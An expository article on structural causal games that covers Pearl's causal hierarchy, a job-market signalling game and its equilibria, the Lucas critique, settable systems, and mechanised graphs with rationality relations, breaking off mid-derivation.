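# Structural causal games: interventions and counterfactuals among strategic agents

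## Causal models, games and a job-market example

A structural causal game is a mathematical model of several agents' choices, used to calculate what would happen if someone changed part of the situation from outside. It combines a structural causal model with a game. A structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, is a set of equations for calculating the effects of such changes. A game, in economics, describes agents whose payoffs depend on one another's choices. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced the combination and its name.

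An example from their article shows why neither tool is enough alone. A firm can see whether a job applicant went to university, but not whether the applicant works hard. Suppose a government sends a worker to university. Whether the worker ends up better off depends on what the firm knows. If the firm has not heard of the scheme, it will treat this degree like any other, and the worker gets whatever graduates get. If it knows that a lottery picked the students, it also knows that a degree is no longer evidence of hard work, and it may change its hiring policy. An ordinary causal model can deal with the uninformed firm, whose policy stays the same. Modelling the informed firm also requires game theory, to explain how firms choose policies.

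### Three levels of causal question

In his short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Questions of association concern what seeing one thing implies about another, such as what a symptom implies about a disease. Questions of intervention are about what will happen if somebody acts, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped a headache that has now gone.

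The levels can give very different answers to what sounds like a single question. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through a small medical model in which the question is whether a drug helps. Each patient has four yes-or-no properties: natural resistance to the disease (R), high blood pressure (Z), taking the drug (X) and survival (Y). Arrows show which property directly influences which:

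R → Z → X → Y, and also R → Y.

The variables with an arrow into Y, here X and R, are the parents of Y. The graph is directed because each line has a head and a tail, and acyclic because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

Each variable also has a conditional distribution, that is, a probability for each of its values given each combination of values of its parents. A quarter of patients are resistant. Of these, 95% have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. On the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. The probability of any complete case history is the product of these pieces:

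$$P(r,z,x,y) = P(r)\,P(z \mid r)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x,r)$$

A graph together with distributions that multiply in this way is a Bayesian network. The graph alone determines some independences, which can be found with a test called d-separation. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. Observing a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path if the arrows run straight through that variable or both point out of it. If both arrows point into the variable, the path is blocked unless we observe that variable or something downstream of it. Two variables are d-separated, given what we have observed, when every path between them is blocked, and they are then independent given those observations.

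In the medical graph, two paths connect resistance and the drug, one through blood pressure and one through survival. Once a doctor has measured a patient's blood pressure, learning whether the patient took the drug gives no more information about resistance. But learning that the patient took the drug and survived reveals a lot about resistance, because only resistant patients survive taking it.

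Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not take it. This comparison is at the level of association, and it makes the drug appear to save lives.

An official who reads these figures orders the drug for everybody. To compute the effect, we replace the distribution that describes how doctors prescribe with the constant "yes", cut the arrow from Z to X, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Pearl writes this operation do(X = 1). Survival is then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25, compared with 0.40 under do(X = 0), when nobody gets the drug. So the drug kills more patients than it saves. It looked good in the records because 86% of resistant patients had been getting it but only 10% of the others, and the survivors were the resistant ones.

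Setting a variable to a fixed value like this is a hard intervention. A soft intervention replaces the rule that determines the variable's value with another rule, as when the official tells doctors to prescribe by tossing a coin.

Both kinds assume that one can replace the equation for the treatment while every other equation stays the same, an assumption that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call autonomy. This is plausible for the drug, since a resistant patient's chance of surviving does not depend on whether a doctor or an official decided on the prescription. It is much less plausible when one of the other equations describes a firm that cares why people hold degrees. Pearl's own note gives a borderline case, in which past sales data alone cannot show what doubling a price will do, because customers will change their behaviour in reaction to the new price.

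### From interventions to counterfactuals

A patient went without the drug and died. Would the drug have saved this patient? Averages over the population do not settle that, because the death itself is evidence about what kind of patient this was. To use the evidence one needs a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable and puts all the randomness into unobserved background variables. In the medical model the background consists of resistance and three further independent yes-or-no variables, which equal 1 with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7:

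- Z = 1 if R = 1 and $U_Z$ = 1, and otherwise Z = 0.
- X = 1 if Z = $U_X$, and otherwise X = 0.
- If X = 1, then Y = R. If X = 0, then Y = 1 when R = $U_Y$, and otherwise Y = 0.

These equations reproduce all the percentages above. They also determine what happens to each patient, because anyone who knows the background values can compute everything else with certainty. Computing the counterfactual then takes three steps.

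1. Abduction. Update the probabilities of the background variables in the light of what happened. A fraction 0.483 of all patients go without the drug and die, and only 0.0105 of all patients do so while being resistant. The probability that this patient was resistant therefore drops from 25% to 0.0105/0.483, or about 2%.
2. Action. Replace the equation for X with X = 1.
3. Prediction. Compute Y in the altered model, using the updated background. On the drug only resistant patients survive, so the answer is about 2%.

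The same procedure covers the lower levels. As *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out, leaving out the action step gives an ordinary prediction from evidence, and leaving out abduction gives the effect of an intervention.

No trial could have produced that 2%, since nobody can bring the dead patients back and treat them differently. Even perfect experimental data may not settle a counterfactual, as a bet discussed by Wang and colleagues shows. Someone offers you 10,000 dollars for calling a coin toss correctly. You call heads and lose. Before the toss neither call was better, so the effect of calling heads rather than tails was zero. But given that you lost, calling heads cost you 10,000 dollars, because tails would have won.

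Under a second, secret set of rules, a hidden draw decides in advance whether you win, whichever side you call. An experimenter who made thousands of people call heads or tails at random would see half of each group win, as with the honest coin. The two sets of equations predict the same results for every experiment, but they give different answers about whether someone who called heads and lost would have won with tails. Under the secret rules, that person would still have lost. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level do not determine the answers at the levels above.

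The action step also involves a choice, and Hammond and colleagues follow Pearl. In Pearl's reading, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes it, the background conditions stay the same in the imagined world, and a modified law explains whatever differs. One could instead keep every law and suppose that the background had been different. For the dead patient, this would probably give a much more optimistic answer, because under the doctors' normal habits a patient who takes the drug is most likely resistant.

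### Games and influence diagrams

The distribution that governs prescribing is given in a causal model, but in a game an agent chooses it. A decision rule gives the probability that an agent takes each available action, for each thing the agent might observe beforehand. An agent's policy is the collection of all its decision rules, and a policy profile consists of one policy for every agent. A rule may be mixed, meaning that it leaves the action partly to chance, as in "hire applicants without a degree four times out of five."

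An agent's best response is a policy that maximizes its expected payoff given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game may have one equilibrium or many.

Textbooks represent a game that unfolds over time as a tree that branches at every chance event and every choice. An influence diagram is instead a graph of variables. It extends the Bayesian network, whose round nodes stand for chance variables, by adding square nodes for decisions and diamond nodes for payoffs. An arrow from a variable into a square means that the agent knows the variable's value when choosing. Influence diagrams began as a tool for a single decision-maker. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended them to several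 agents, and the journal version has the same title (Koller and Milch, 2003).

One attraction of these diagrams is that they can be much smaller than game trees. Koller and Milch imagine a road that advances through undeveloped land, where each of n landowners sees only what the neighbours immediately behind have built before deciding what to build. Their diagram grows in proportion to n, while the tree for the same game grows exponentially. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, add that the graph also shows some structure that a tree obscures, but grant that trees are sometimes better for problems in which different choices lead to very different continuations.

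Assigning a decision rule to every square turns the diagram into an ordinary Bayesian network, from which one can compute each agent's expected payoff. The diagram still lacks two things needed for causal analysis. First, the arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams need not represent causal influence, whereas those in a causal game must. Second, the diagram has a node for what the firm does but none for the policy behind it, so Hammond and colleagues add nodes called mechanism variables.

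### The job market

The job-market example is what economists call a signalling game. The worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. The firm then sees whether the worker has a degree and decides whether to offer a job. In the diagram, temperament is a round node with an arrow to the worker's square, and an arrow runs from the worker's square to the firm's. No arrow runs from temperament to the firm's square, because the firm cannot observe temperament. The worker's diamond has arrows from all three nodes, and the firm's diamond has arrows from temperament and the hiring decision.

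A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2.

| Worker and firm's decision | Worker's payoff without university | Worker's payoff with university | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, job offer | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working, rejection | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lazy, job offer | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Lazy, rejection | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The degree itself adds nothing to the firm's payoff. Its only possible use is as evidence of temperament.

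To find the equilibria, let a be the probability that the firm offers a job to a graduate, and b the probability that it offers one to a non-graduate. A hard-working worker expects 5a − 1 from going to university and 5b from staying away, so prefers to go when a − b is more than 1/5. A lazy worker expects 5a − 2 from going and 5b from staying away, so prefers to go when a − b is more than 2/5. A worker for whom a − b exactly equals the threshold is indifferent and may go, stay away, or mix.

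The firm's decision depends on m, the probability that the applicant is hard-working given the applicant's education. An offer gives the firm an average payoff of 3m − 2(1 − m) = 5m − 2, and a rejection gives it −m. The firm therefore prefers to hire when m is more than 1/3, prefers to reject when m is less, and is indifferent at 1/3. Half of all workers are hard-working, so a firm that learns nothing from the applicant's education will hire.

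Suppose nobody goes to university. Non-graduates are then a fair sample of all workers, m is 1/2, and the firm hires them for certain, so b = 1. No value of a from 0 to 1 can make the gap positive, so nobody wants to go, whatever the firm would do with a graduate.

Suppose instead that everybody goes. Then the graduates are a representative sample of workers, and a = 1. A lazy worker keeps going only if the gap a − b is at least 2/5, so b must be at most 3/5. Any such b works, because the firm never meets a non-graduate.

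In the remaining cases, education carries some information. A lazy worker needs a larger gap in hiring probability than a hard-working one to go to university, so if the lazy ever go, the hard-working always do. If the hard-working always went and the lazy never did, the firm would hire every graduate and reject every non-graduate. The gap would be 1 and the lazy would want to go as well, so this is not an equilibrium. There is also no equilibrium in which the lazy go only some of the time. Every non-graduate would still be lazy and at least half of the graduates would be hard-working, so the gap would still be 1, whereas a lazy worker mixes only at a gap of 2/5.

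One possibility remains, in which the lazy stay away and the hard-working go with some probability x strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing requires indifference, so the gap is 1/5. All graduates are hard-working, which gives a = 1, and therefore b = 4/5. But the firm mixes only if it is indifferent too, which means that exactly a third of non-graduates must be hard-working:

$$\frac{(1-x)/2}{(1-x)/2 + 1/2} = \frac{1-x}{2-x} = \frac{1}{3}$$

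The solution is x = 1/2. It is consistent, because lazy workers do stay away from university at a gap of 1/5. Each side's mixing probability is the one that makes the other side indifferent. The firm's 4/5 does this for a hard-working worker deciding whether to go to university, and the worker's 1/2 does it for the firm's decision about non-graduates.

There are thus three families of equilibria, the same three that Hammond and colleagues list.

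| Equilibrium | Offer rate, graduates (a) | Offer rate, non-graduates (b) | Hard-working worker's payoff | Lazy worker's payoff | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half of the hard-working go | 1 | 4/5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Everybody goes | 1 | anything from 0 to 3/5 | 4 | 3 | 7/2 |

The firm's expected payoff is 1/2 in every equilibrium, because offering everybody a job is a best response in each and earns (3 − 2)/2. The firm is therefore indifferent between the equilibria, but the worker's payoff varies a lot between them. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't select one, so a question such as "how well does the worker do?" has three answers.

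The ranges in the table deserve some suspicion. When nobody goes to university, a rational firm would turn a graduate away only if it believed that at least two graduates in three were lazy, which is a strange belief when university costs the lazy more. Nash equilibrium allows this belief because a best response has to do well only in situations that arise with positive probability, and in this equilibrium no graduate ever applies. The value of a therefore affects nobody until someone outside the game sends a worker to university without telling the firm. Then a is the probability that this worker gets a job.

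## Forecasting the effect of a policy on people who adapt, 1976 to 2009

The firm in the job-market example may change how it hires when a government openly changes who graduates. Economists met this difficulty in the 1970s in models of whole economies. They had fitted large systems of equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices to past data and used them to advise governments on which policy to choose. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this use was invalid, even for models that forecast well. Economists call his argument the Lucas critique.

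### Lucas's argument

The models Lucas had in mind share a general form:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ describes the economy in period t, $x_t$ contains variables set from outside, such as tax rates, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. θ is a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, the economist runs the equation forward with the planned values of x and compares the result with that of another plan. This works only if θ is the same under both plans, which is the autonomy assumption again.

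Lucas objected that F and θ summarize decisions. Households and firms make the best decisions they can given their expectations, and a household deciding how much to save has some expectation about its future taxes. A new tax policy gives it reason to expect something different, so its best decision rule changes, and so does θ. Anyone who holds θ fixed assumes that people keep their old expectations even though their future has changed.

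A very small economy is enough to see the problem. Let y be the percentage by which output exceeds its trend, p the inflation rate and $p^e$ the rate that people expected. Suppose output departs from its trend only when inflation surprises people:

$$y = 0.5\,(p - p^e)$$

For many years inflation has averaged 2%, with some random variation, and everybody expects 2%. An economist who plots output (y, in percent above trend) against inflation (p, in percent) will find the line y = 0.5p − 1. The line fits perfectly, and another decade of data will only make the economist more confident. At 6% inflation the line gives y = 2, so a central bank that wants more output raises average inflation to 6%. If nobody knows about the change, output in the first year is 2% above trend. Once people expect 6%, however, the relation becomes y = 0.5p − 3, so output is back at its trend on average and inflation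 is still higher.

This is a stripped-down version of an example that Lucas aimed at the Phillips curve, the statistical relation between high inflation and low unemployment. His version also explains where a number like 0.5 comes from. Each seller sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. If its price goes up, either customers want more of this particular good, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices are rising, which is not. The seller's best guess is a bit of both. Averaged over all markets, this gives

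$$y = \beta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(p - p^e)$$

where β measures how readily sellers shift production between periods, τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. With β = 1 and equal variances, the coefficient is 0.5. If policy becomes so erratic that σ² triples, the coefficient falls to 0.25, because sellers now have good reason to put most price changes down to general inflation. The slope of the fitted line therefore depends on policy too.

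The size of the errors depends on the case. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect business investment, implicitly assuming that firms regard every change as permanent. But a government that offers a tax credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy machines now rather than later. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, and assumed that firms know this pattern. In his calculation, switching the credit on raised the capital that firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the assumption of permanence implied. He also assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if delays were modeled more realistically.

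Errors of this kind may not fade with time. In Lucas's account of consumption, people spend in line with the income they expect in the long run, which they estimate from their past incomes. If the government announces a permanent, fixed supplement, they will start spending more at once, while an equation fitted to past incomes forecasts a slow rise. That error eventually disappears, but if the supplement grows at a constant rate, the forecast generally stays wrong by a constant proportion permanently.

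The models still forecast well in the short term, as Lucas granted, because forecasters kept re-estimating the equations and adjusted the constants when recent errors were all in the same direction. These corrections let them follow θ as it drifted. That helps with the next few quarters, but it can't predict where θ will end up under a policy that nobody has tried.

### What stays fixed under which intervention

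Lucas proposed to describe a policy as a rule with parameters λ, and to let people's behaviour depend on that rule:

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

with $\eta_t$ another random shock. A change of policy is a change in λ. It alters the future course of x, and it also alters θ. The economist's task is then to estimate the function θ(λ), and the usual way to go about it is to model what people want and what constrains them, which the policy does not alter, and to work out their best decision rule afresh for each policy. In the inflation example, β and τ² are the parts that a central bank leaves alone, whereas $p^e$ and σ² depend on what it does.

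| Intervention | What changes besides inflation | Does y = 0.5p − 1 still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise inflation to 6% for one year, unannounced | Nothing | Yes, y = 2 |
| Announce an average of 6% and keep to it | Expected inflation rises to 6% | No, output is at trend on average |
| Keep the 2% average but triple σ² | The coefficient falls to 0.25 | No, the line is too steep |

The fitted line combines two equations, one for how output responds to unexpected inflation and one for how people form expectations. In the causal graph, expected inflation depends on the bank's rule but not on this year's actual inflation. Setting inflation for a single year therefore leaves expectations unchanged, while replacing the rule changes them. The later literature on causal games similarly distinguishes post-policy from pre-policy interventions by whether agents could take the change into account when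 they chose their policies.

To calculate the new expectations, Lucas assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. But he thought that if a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people will learn the new policy gradually, and economists cannot forecast how they will behave in the meantime. Economists have some hope of predicting people's response only when they understand the new rule, so policymakers who want reliable forecasts must explain the rule to the public. Lucas argued that economists can scientifically evaluate fixed rules but not discretion, though he did not claim that rules work better.

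One early attempt to apply the idea, *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, simulated different rates of money growth in two existing models of the American economy, letting expectations respond to the policy.

However, according to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the strategy of Lucas and his ally Thomas Sargent is itself open to the logic of the critique. If a government picks its rule for reasons, rational citizens can think about those reasons and will partly expect the change before it happens. A model in which λ jumps once, to everybody's surprise, therefore gives citizens less foresight than rational expectations requires. Grossman proposed modelling the government's choice as well, which in game terms makes the government one of the players.

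### Replies from practice

By 1982 academic macroeconomists had largely accepted the critique. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, reported that they regarded the conventional methods as discredited, but he thought the reaction had gone too far. He considered it a mistake to describe every policy decision as a choice among permanent rules, since central banks mostly make smaller decisions, such as where to set interest rates this month. Sims (2007), in *Monetary Policy Models*, still complained that many economists had taken the critique to mean that these monthly decisions were trivial and that economists had nothing useful to say about them.

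The inflation example shows why such decisions might escape the critique. Suppose inflation has often wandered between 1% and 3% around its 2% average, and this year the bank deliberately aims for 3%. People have seen such years before and have no reason to revise their expectations, so output is 0.5% above trend, as the fitted line predicts. If the bank aims for 3% every year, people will notice, and the line will no longer predict output correctly.

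Lucas had already rejected a related defence, that θ changes too slowly to matter over a few quarters. His counterexample was an income-tax surcharge that the government explicitly describes as temporary. People don't cut their spending much for a tax that will soon end, so the share of disposable income they spend jumps immediately. The disagreement is therefore about whether people see a given policy change as a continuation of the existing rule. The fitted equation can't settle this because it has no separate term for what people believe about the rule.

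Other economists asked whether the problem shows up in data. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, discuss super exogeneity as one of the conditions for reliable policy analysis. For example, an equation might explain how much money people hold by the interest rate and other variables. The interest rate is super exogenous for this equation if one can estimate the equation without modelling how interest rates come about, and if its coefficients stay the same when that process changes. Economists can test the second condition by finding the dates when the behaviour of interest rates changed and checking whether the coefficients changed too. If they did not, people's adaptation to policy has not disturbed this equation.

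Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence in each. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique. Their own example, the demand for money in the United Kingdom, was evidence against the critique, and they found many other studies with similar results.

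This is a serious objection to anyone who dismisses fitted equations on principle. It weakens the argument itself less, because the argument is conditional: if a coefficient reflects decisions that depend on expected policy, then a new policy will change it. The argument does not cover coefficients that reflect habit, or policy changes that people barely notice. The tests can also examine only policy changes that have already happened. An equation may pass them all and still fail under a larger change, and a small shift in a coefficient is hard to detect in a short run of data. It seems that autonomy has to be checked separately for each equation and each intervention, which is roughly what causal modellers would say.

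### Settable systems

The sellers in Lucas's example respond to prices, and no single seller is big enough to affect the others. With only a few agents, each one's best decision may depend on what the others do, which makes the equations for their decisions circular. In *Settable Systems*, White and Chalak (2009) tried to extend causal modelling to such cases.

The obstacle, as they saw it, was a condition in Pearl's definition of a causal model: for any values of the background variables, the equations must have exactly one solution. Consider Ralph and Alice, who are choosing between a boxing match and the opera. Ralph prefers boxing and Alice prefers opera, but each would rather go along with the other than spend the evening alone. Their best responses are

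Ralph's choice = Alice's choice, and Alice's choice = Ralph's choice.

These equations have two solutions, one with both players at the boxing match and one with both at the opera. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The equations for that game have no solution. Joseph Halpern had already relaxed Pearl's condition in 2000. White and Chalak objected that without a unique solution, Halpern's version no longer defines how one variable responds to another, which causal claims require.

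They split every variable in two. Its response is the value that it takes when its own equation determines it, and its setting is a value that someone imposes from outside. The equations then become

Ralph's response = Alice's setting, and Alice's response = Ralph's setting.

The equations are no longer circular, because no quantity on the left also appears on the right. Each one clearly describes the effect of an intervention. For example, switching Alice's setting from boxing to opera changes Ralph's response from boxing to opera. The same method works for matching pennies. White and Chalak draw a separate causal graph for each equation, one with an arrow from Alice to Ralph and one from Ralph to Alice. Overlaying the graphs produces a loop, which they regard as an artifact of the drawing.

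Lucas's remedy fits this notation neatly, with the policy rule λ as a setting and people's behaviour θ as the response.

But each of the two equations describes only what one person does when the other's choice is fixed. To predict where Ralph and Alice will go, the model must let both respond at once. White and Chalak divide the variables into groups whose members respond together. When each player forms a separate group, the response functions are the players' best responses. When both players are in one group, their joint response is meant to be a Nash equilibrium, so the two descriptions are consistent.

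With two equilibria, however, the joint response is not uniquely defined. White and Chalak define an effect as the difference between the responses under two settings, which has no single value if each setting has two possible responses. Their models therefore need a rule that picks one equilibrium. They include this rule among the system's fixed features, which they call attributes, along with the players' payoffs and available actions.

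If one equilibrium gives both players more than the other does, there is a convention of selecting it. White and Chalak admit that no such convention exists for the game between Ralph and Alice, although a more elaborate version, in which the players lack some information about each other, has only one equilibrium. Matching pennies without randomization may have no valid joint model, because it has no equilibrium to select. If players may randomize, Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium in games like these, but there can still be several.

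In the job market, the selection rule determines how well the worker does. Predicting the effect of a university subsidy requires a rule for the situation before the subsidy and for the situation after it, and part of the calculated effect may come from the rule. The modeller would also have to turn the cost of university from an attribute into a variable, because attributes are constants and so cannot be causes. White and Chalak allow this, since they leave the choice of what to treat as an attribute partly to the modeller's convenience.

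White and Chalak pointed out that the algorithm for solving Koller and Milch's influence diagrams picks arbitrarily when it finds several equilibria. Hammond and colleagues note that settable systems specify how an equilibrium is selected. A causal game leaves the selection open, and one asks instead whether, for example, an intervention would raise an agent's expected payoff in every equilibrium.

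## Putting agents' choice of strategy into the causal graph, 2002 to 2023

Suppose nobody in the job market goes to university and the firm hires everyone, which is one of the equilibria. If we put these policies into Koller and Milch's diagram, it becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. Now suppose the share of hard-working people falls from a half to a quarter, and everyone knows it. In the network, we change only the probability of each temperament, so the firm still hires everyone. It now loses 3/4 per applicant on average, but would lose only 1/4 by rejecting everyone. A rational firm would change its policy, but nothing in the diagram connects that policy to the share of hard-working people.

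Adding an arrow from temperament to the firm's decision would not help, because it would mean that the firm can see each applicant's temperament. The firm responds to the proportion of hard-working people, which is not a node. The worker's policy is not a node either, although the firm needs to know it to judge how strongly a degree counts as evidence. As Hammond and colleagues point out, game theorists traditionally leave the procedure for solving a game outside the model. Solving the game again after each change gives the right policies, but the graph still does not show what those policies depend on.

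### Nodes for distributions

The statistician Philip Dawid had already added such nodes to influence diagrams in 2002, for a different reason: he was concerned with what gives an arrow causal meaning. Suppose hard-working people have more degrees than lazy people. A graph can reproduce this pattern exactly whether its arrow runs from temperament to degree or from degree to temperament. Dawid's *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) compares the arrows of a purely probabilistic graph to the construction lines on an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house.

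His remedy is to draw the intervention as a node too. The degree gets a new parent, an indicator that is "idle" when people decide for themselves and otherwise states which value somebody has imposed. The indicator has no probabilities, since it represents an outsider's decision. Once we add it, the two graphs make different claims:

- indicator → degree ← temperament
- indicator → degree → temperament

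In the upper graph, both arrows point into the degree, so the path from the indicator to temperament is blocked and sending people to university cannot change their temperament. In the lower graph the path is open, so sending them to university can change it. The causal claim is now a claim about independence from the indicator, which one can check by d-separation. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) later formally justified using d-separation on graphs that mix random and non-random variables. According to *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011), reading every arrow in a graph causally, as Pearl does, amounts to assuming such an indicator for every variable.

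Dawid also used what he called an extended influence diagram, which gives each variable a new parent that represents the variable's whole distribution. In the medical example, the drug variable's new parent would have the value "90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest." If an official tells doctors to toss a coin, this value changes to "50% of everybody." A soft intervention on the drug is then the same as a hard intervention on the drug's new parent.

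Dawid drew no arrows between these added parents, so changing one distribution leaves all the others as they are. This is the autonomy assumption in graphical form. The assumption suits the doctors and patients well enough, but for the firm the graph would need an arrow from the share of hard-working people to the hiring policy.

Koller and Milch had drawn some arrows of this kind in what they called a relevance graph. Its nodes are decision rules, and an arrow runs from one rule to another if the best choice of the second can depend on the first. They used the graph to find rules that can be optimized separately. But it has no nodes for probabilities or payoffs, so it cannot show a fall in the share of hard-working people.

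### The mechanised graph of the job market

Hammond and colleagues' mechanised graph includes Dawid's extra parents, with arrows between them like Koller and Milch's. They call these parents mechanism variables, because each one determines how a variable in the game gets its value. The mechanism variable for a decision contains a decision rule, written Π. For any other variable, it contains a set of probabilities or payoffs, written Θ, and is called a parameter variable.

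The job-market graph takes three steps to build.

1. Draw the game itself. Let T be the worker's temperament, G the decision about going to university, J the firm's decision about the job, W the worker's payoff and F the firm's payoff. There are seven arrows: T → G, G → J, three into W from T, G and J, and two into F from T and J.
2. Give each of the five variables its own mechanism variable, with an arrow from the mechanism to the variable. This is Dawid's extended diagram for the game.
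3. Draw arrows into the two decision rules from every mechanism that the agent might take into account. Each rule can have up to four of these, one from each of the other mechanisms.

| Mechanism variable | What it contains | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\Theta_T$ | The share p of workers who are hard-working | 1/2 |
| $\Pi_G$ | The probabilities x and y that a hard-working and a lazy worker go to university | The worker chooses them |
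| $\Pi_J$ | The probabilities a and b that the firm offers a job to a graduate and to a non-graduate | The firm chooses them |
| $\Theta_W$ | The worker's payoffs | 5 for a job, minus 1 or 2 for university |
| $\Theta_F$ | The firm's payoffs | 3, −1, −2 or 0 |

Once every mechanism has a value, the lower part of the graph is an ordinary Bayesian network, and the probability of any complete history is again a product:

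$$P(t,g,j,w,f \mid \text{mechanisms}) = P(t \mid \Theta_T)\,P(g \mid t, \Pi_G)\,P(j \mid g, \Pi_J)\,P(w \mid t,g,j,\Theta_W)\,P(f \mid t,j,\Theta_F)$$

The upper part of the graph contains a loop. The firm's best rule depends on which workers go to university, and the worker's best rule depends on whom the firm hires, so there are arrows $\Pi_G \to \Pi_J$ and $\Pi_J \to \Pi_G$. The worker still moves before the firm, but each side picks its rule with the other's rule in mind. White and Chalak found the same loop between Ralph and Alice and removed it by splitting every variable into a setting and a response. Hammond and colleagues keep the loop and specify what each agent may choose given the rest.

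### Rationality relations

A function that takes the other mechanisms as input and outputs the agent's rule can lose equilibria, because a best response need not be unique. In the job market, when the gap in hiring probability a − b is exactly 1/5, hard-working workers are indifferent about university, so there are infinitely many best responses. One of the three kinds of equilibrium exists only at that gap. A function would have to choose one response there, and unless it chose 1/2 for the hard-working, that equilibrium would be lost.

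The framework therefore uses a relation, that is, a set of permitted pairs of input and output. Each decision D has a rationality relation $r_D$, which pairs values of the other mechanisms with decision rules that the agent might choose in response. The relation must be serial, meaning that every possible input has at least one permitted response. For an agent who plays best responses, it is

$$\pi_D \in r_D^{BR}(m) \iff \pi_D \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi_D} \sum_{U \in U^i} E_{(\hat\pi_D,\, \pi_{-D})}[U]$$

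Here m denotes the values of all the other mechanisms, including the other decision rules $\pi_{-D}$, and $U^i$ is the set of payoff variables of agent i, who makes decision D. The right-hand side is the set of available rules $\hat\pi_D$ that maximize the agent's total expected payoff when the other mechanisms are held fixed.

A policy profile that satisfies all the relations at once is a rational outcome. The earlier search for equilibria went around the loop, checking whether each policy was a permitted response to the other. This check fails if only the hard-working go to university, because the firm's response makes the lazy want to go too. It succeeds if half of the hard-working go and the firm hires 4/5 of non-graduates, because each policy is then a permitted response to the other.

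Under best response, the rational outcomes of the job market are exactly its Nash equilibria, as in any game where each agent has a single decision. When agents have several decisions, the two can differ, because the best-response formula improves one decision rule at a time and holds the agent's other rules fixed. For example, an agent might earn 1 for pressing two buttons and lose 1 for pressing only one. Never pressing either button satisfies both relations, since changing one rule alone cannot help, but it is not an equilibrium, because changing both rules earns 1.

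Seriality, which means that each player has a rational response to anything the others do, doesn't guarantee a rational outcome. In matching pennies without randomization, each player has a best response to either choice the other makes, but in no pair of choices are both players making a best response. A game may also have many rational outcomes, each with its own Bayesian network, so a causal question can have more than one answer.

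An agent with limited time or computing power may satisfice, settling for a rule that is good enough rather than the best one. Hammond and colleagues note that a rationality relation can describe this too, by permitting every rule whose expected payoff is within some tolerance ε of the best available. This relation is serial because a best response always qualifies.

In the job market example, if the firm plays best responses and the worker has a tolerance of 3/2, it becomes a rational outcome for only hard-working workers to go to university. The worker then earns 4 when hard-working and 0 when lazy, an average of 2, and could earn 7/2 by always going, so the loss is exactly 3/2. This tolerance is very large, but the example shows that the choice of rationality relation can decide whether a degree is perfect evidence of hard work. The choice also matters to the firm, which earns 3/2 in this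 outcome and 1/2 in every Nash equilibrium.

A modeller could also write a relation for agents who act at random or choose their worst option. The framework gives no reason to prefer one relation over another, so the modeller has to justify the choice from what is known about the agents.

### Which arrows matter

Hammond and colleagues draw an arrow from another mechanism to a decision rule only if that mechanism is relevant, meaning that changing it alone can change the set of permitted responses for at least one setting of the others. Each decision rule in the job market may therefore not need all four arrows from the other mechanisms. This criterion gives arrows between mechanisms an exact meaning, which Dawid complained is missing from many causal graphs. Later work reverses the procedure and looks for agents by changing mechanisms and seeing which other mechanisms change in response.

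For best response, one can find the relevant mechanisms from the graph without solving the game. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives the proof, which starts from the way an expected payoff breaks into parts. Write o for what the agent observes before decision D, and d for the action taken:

$$E[U] = \sum_{o} P(o) \sum_{d} \pi_D(d \mid o)\; E[U \mid d, o]$$

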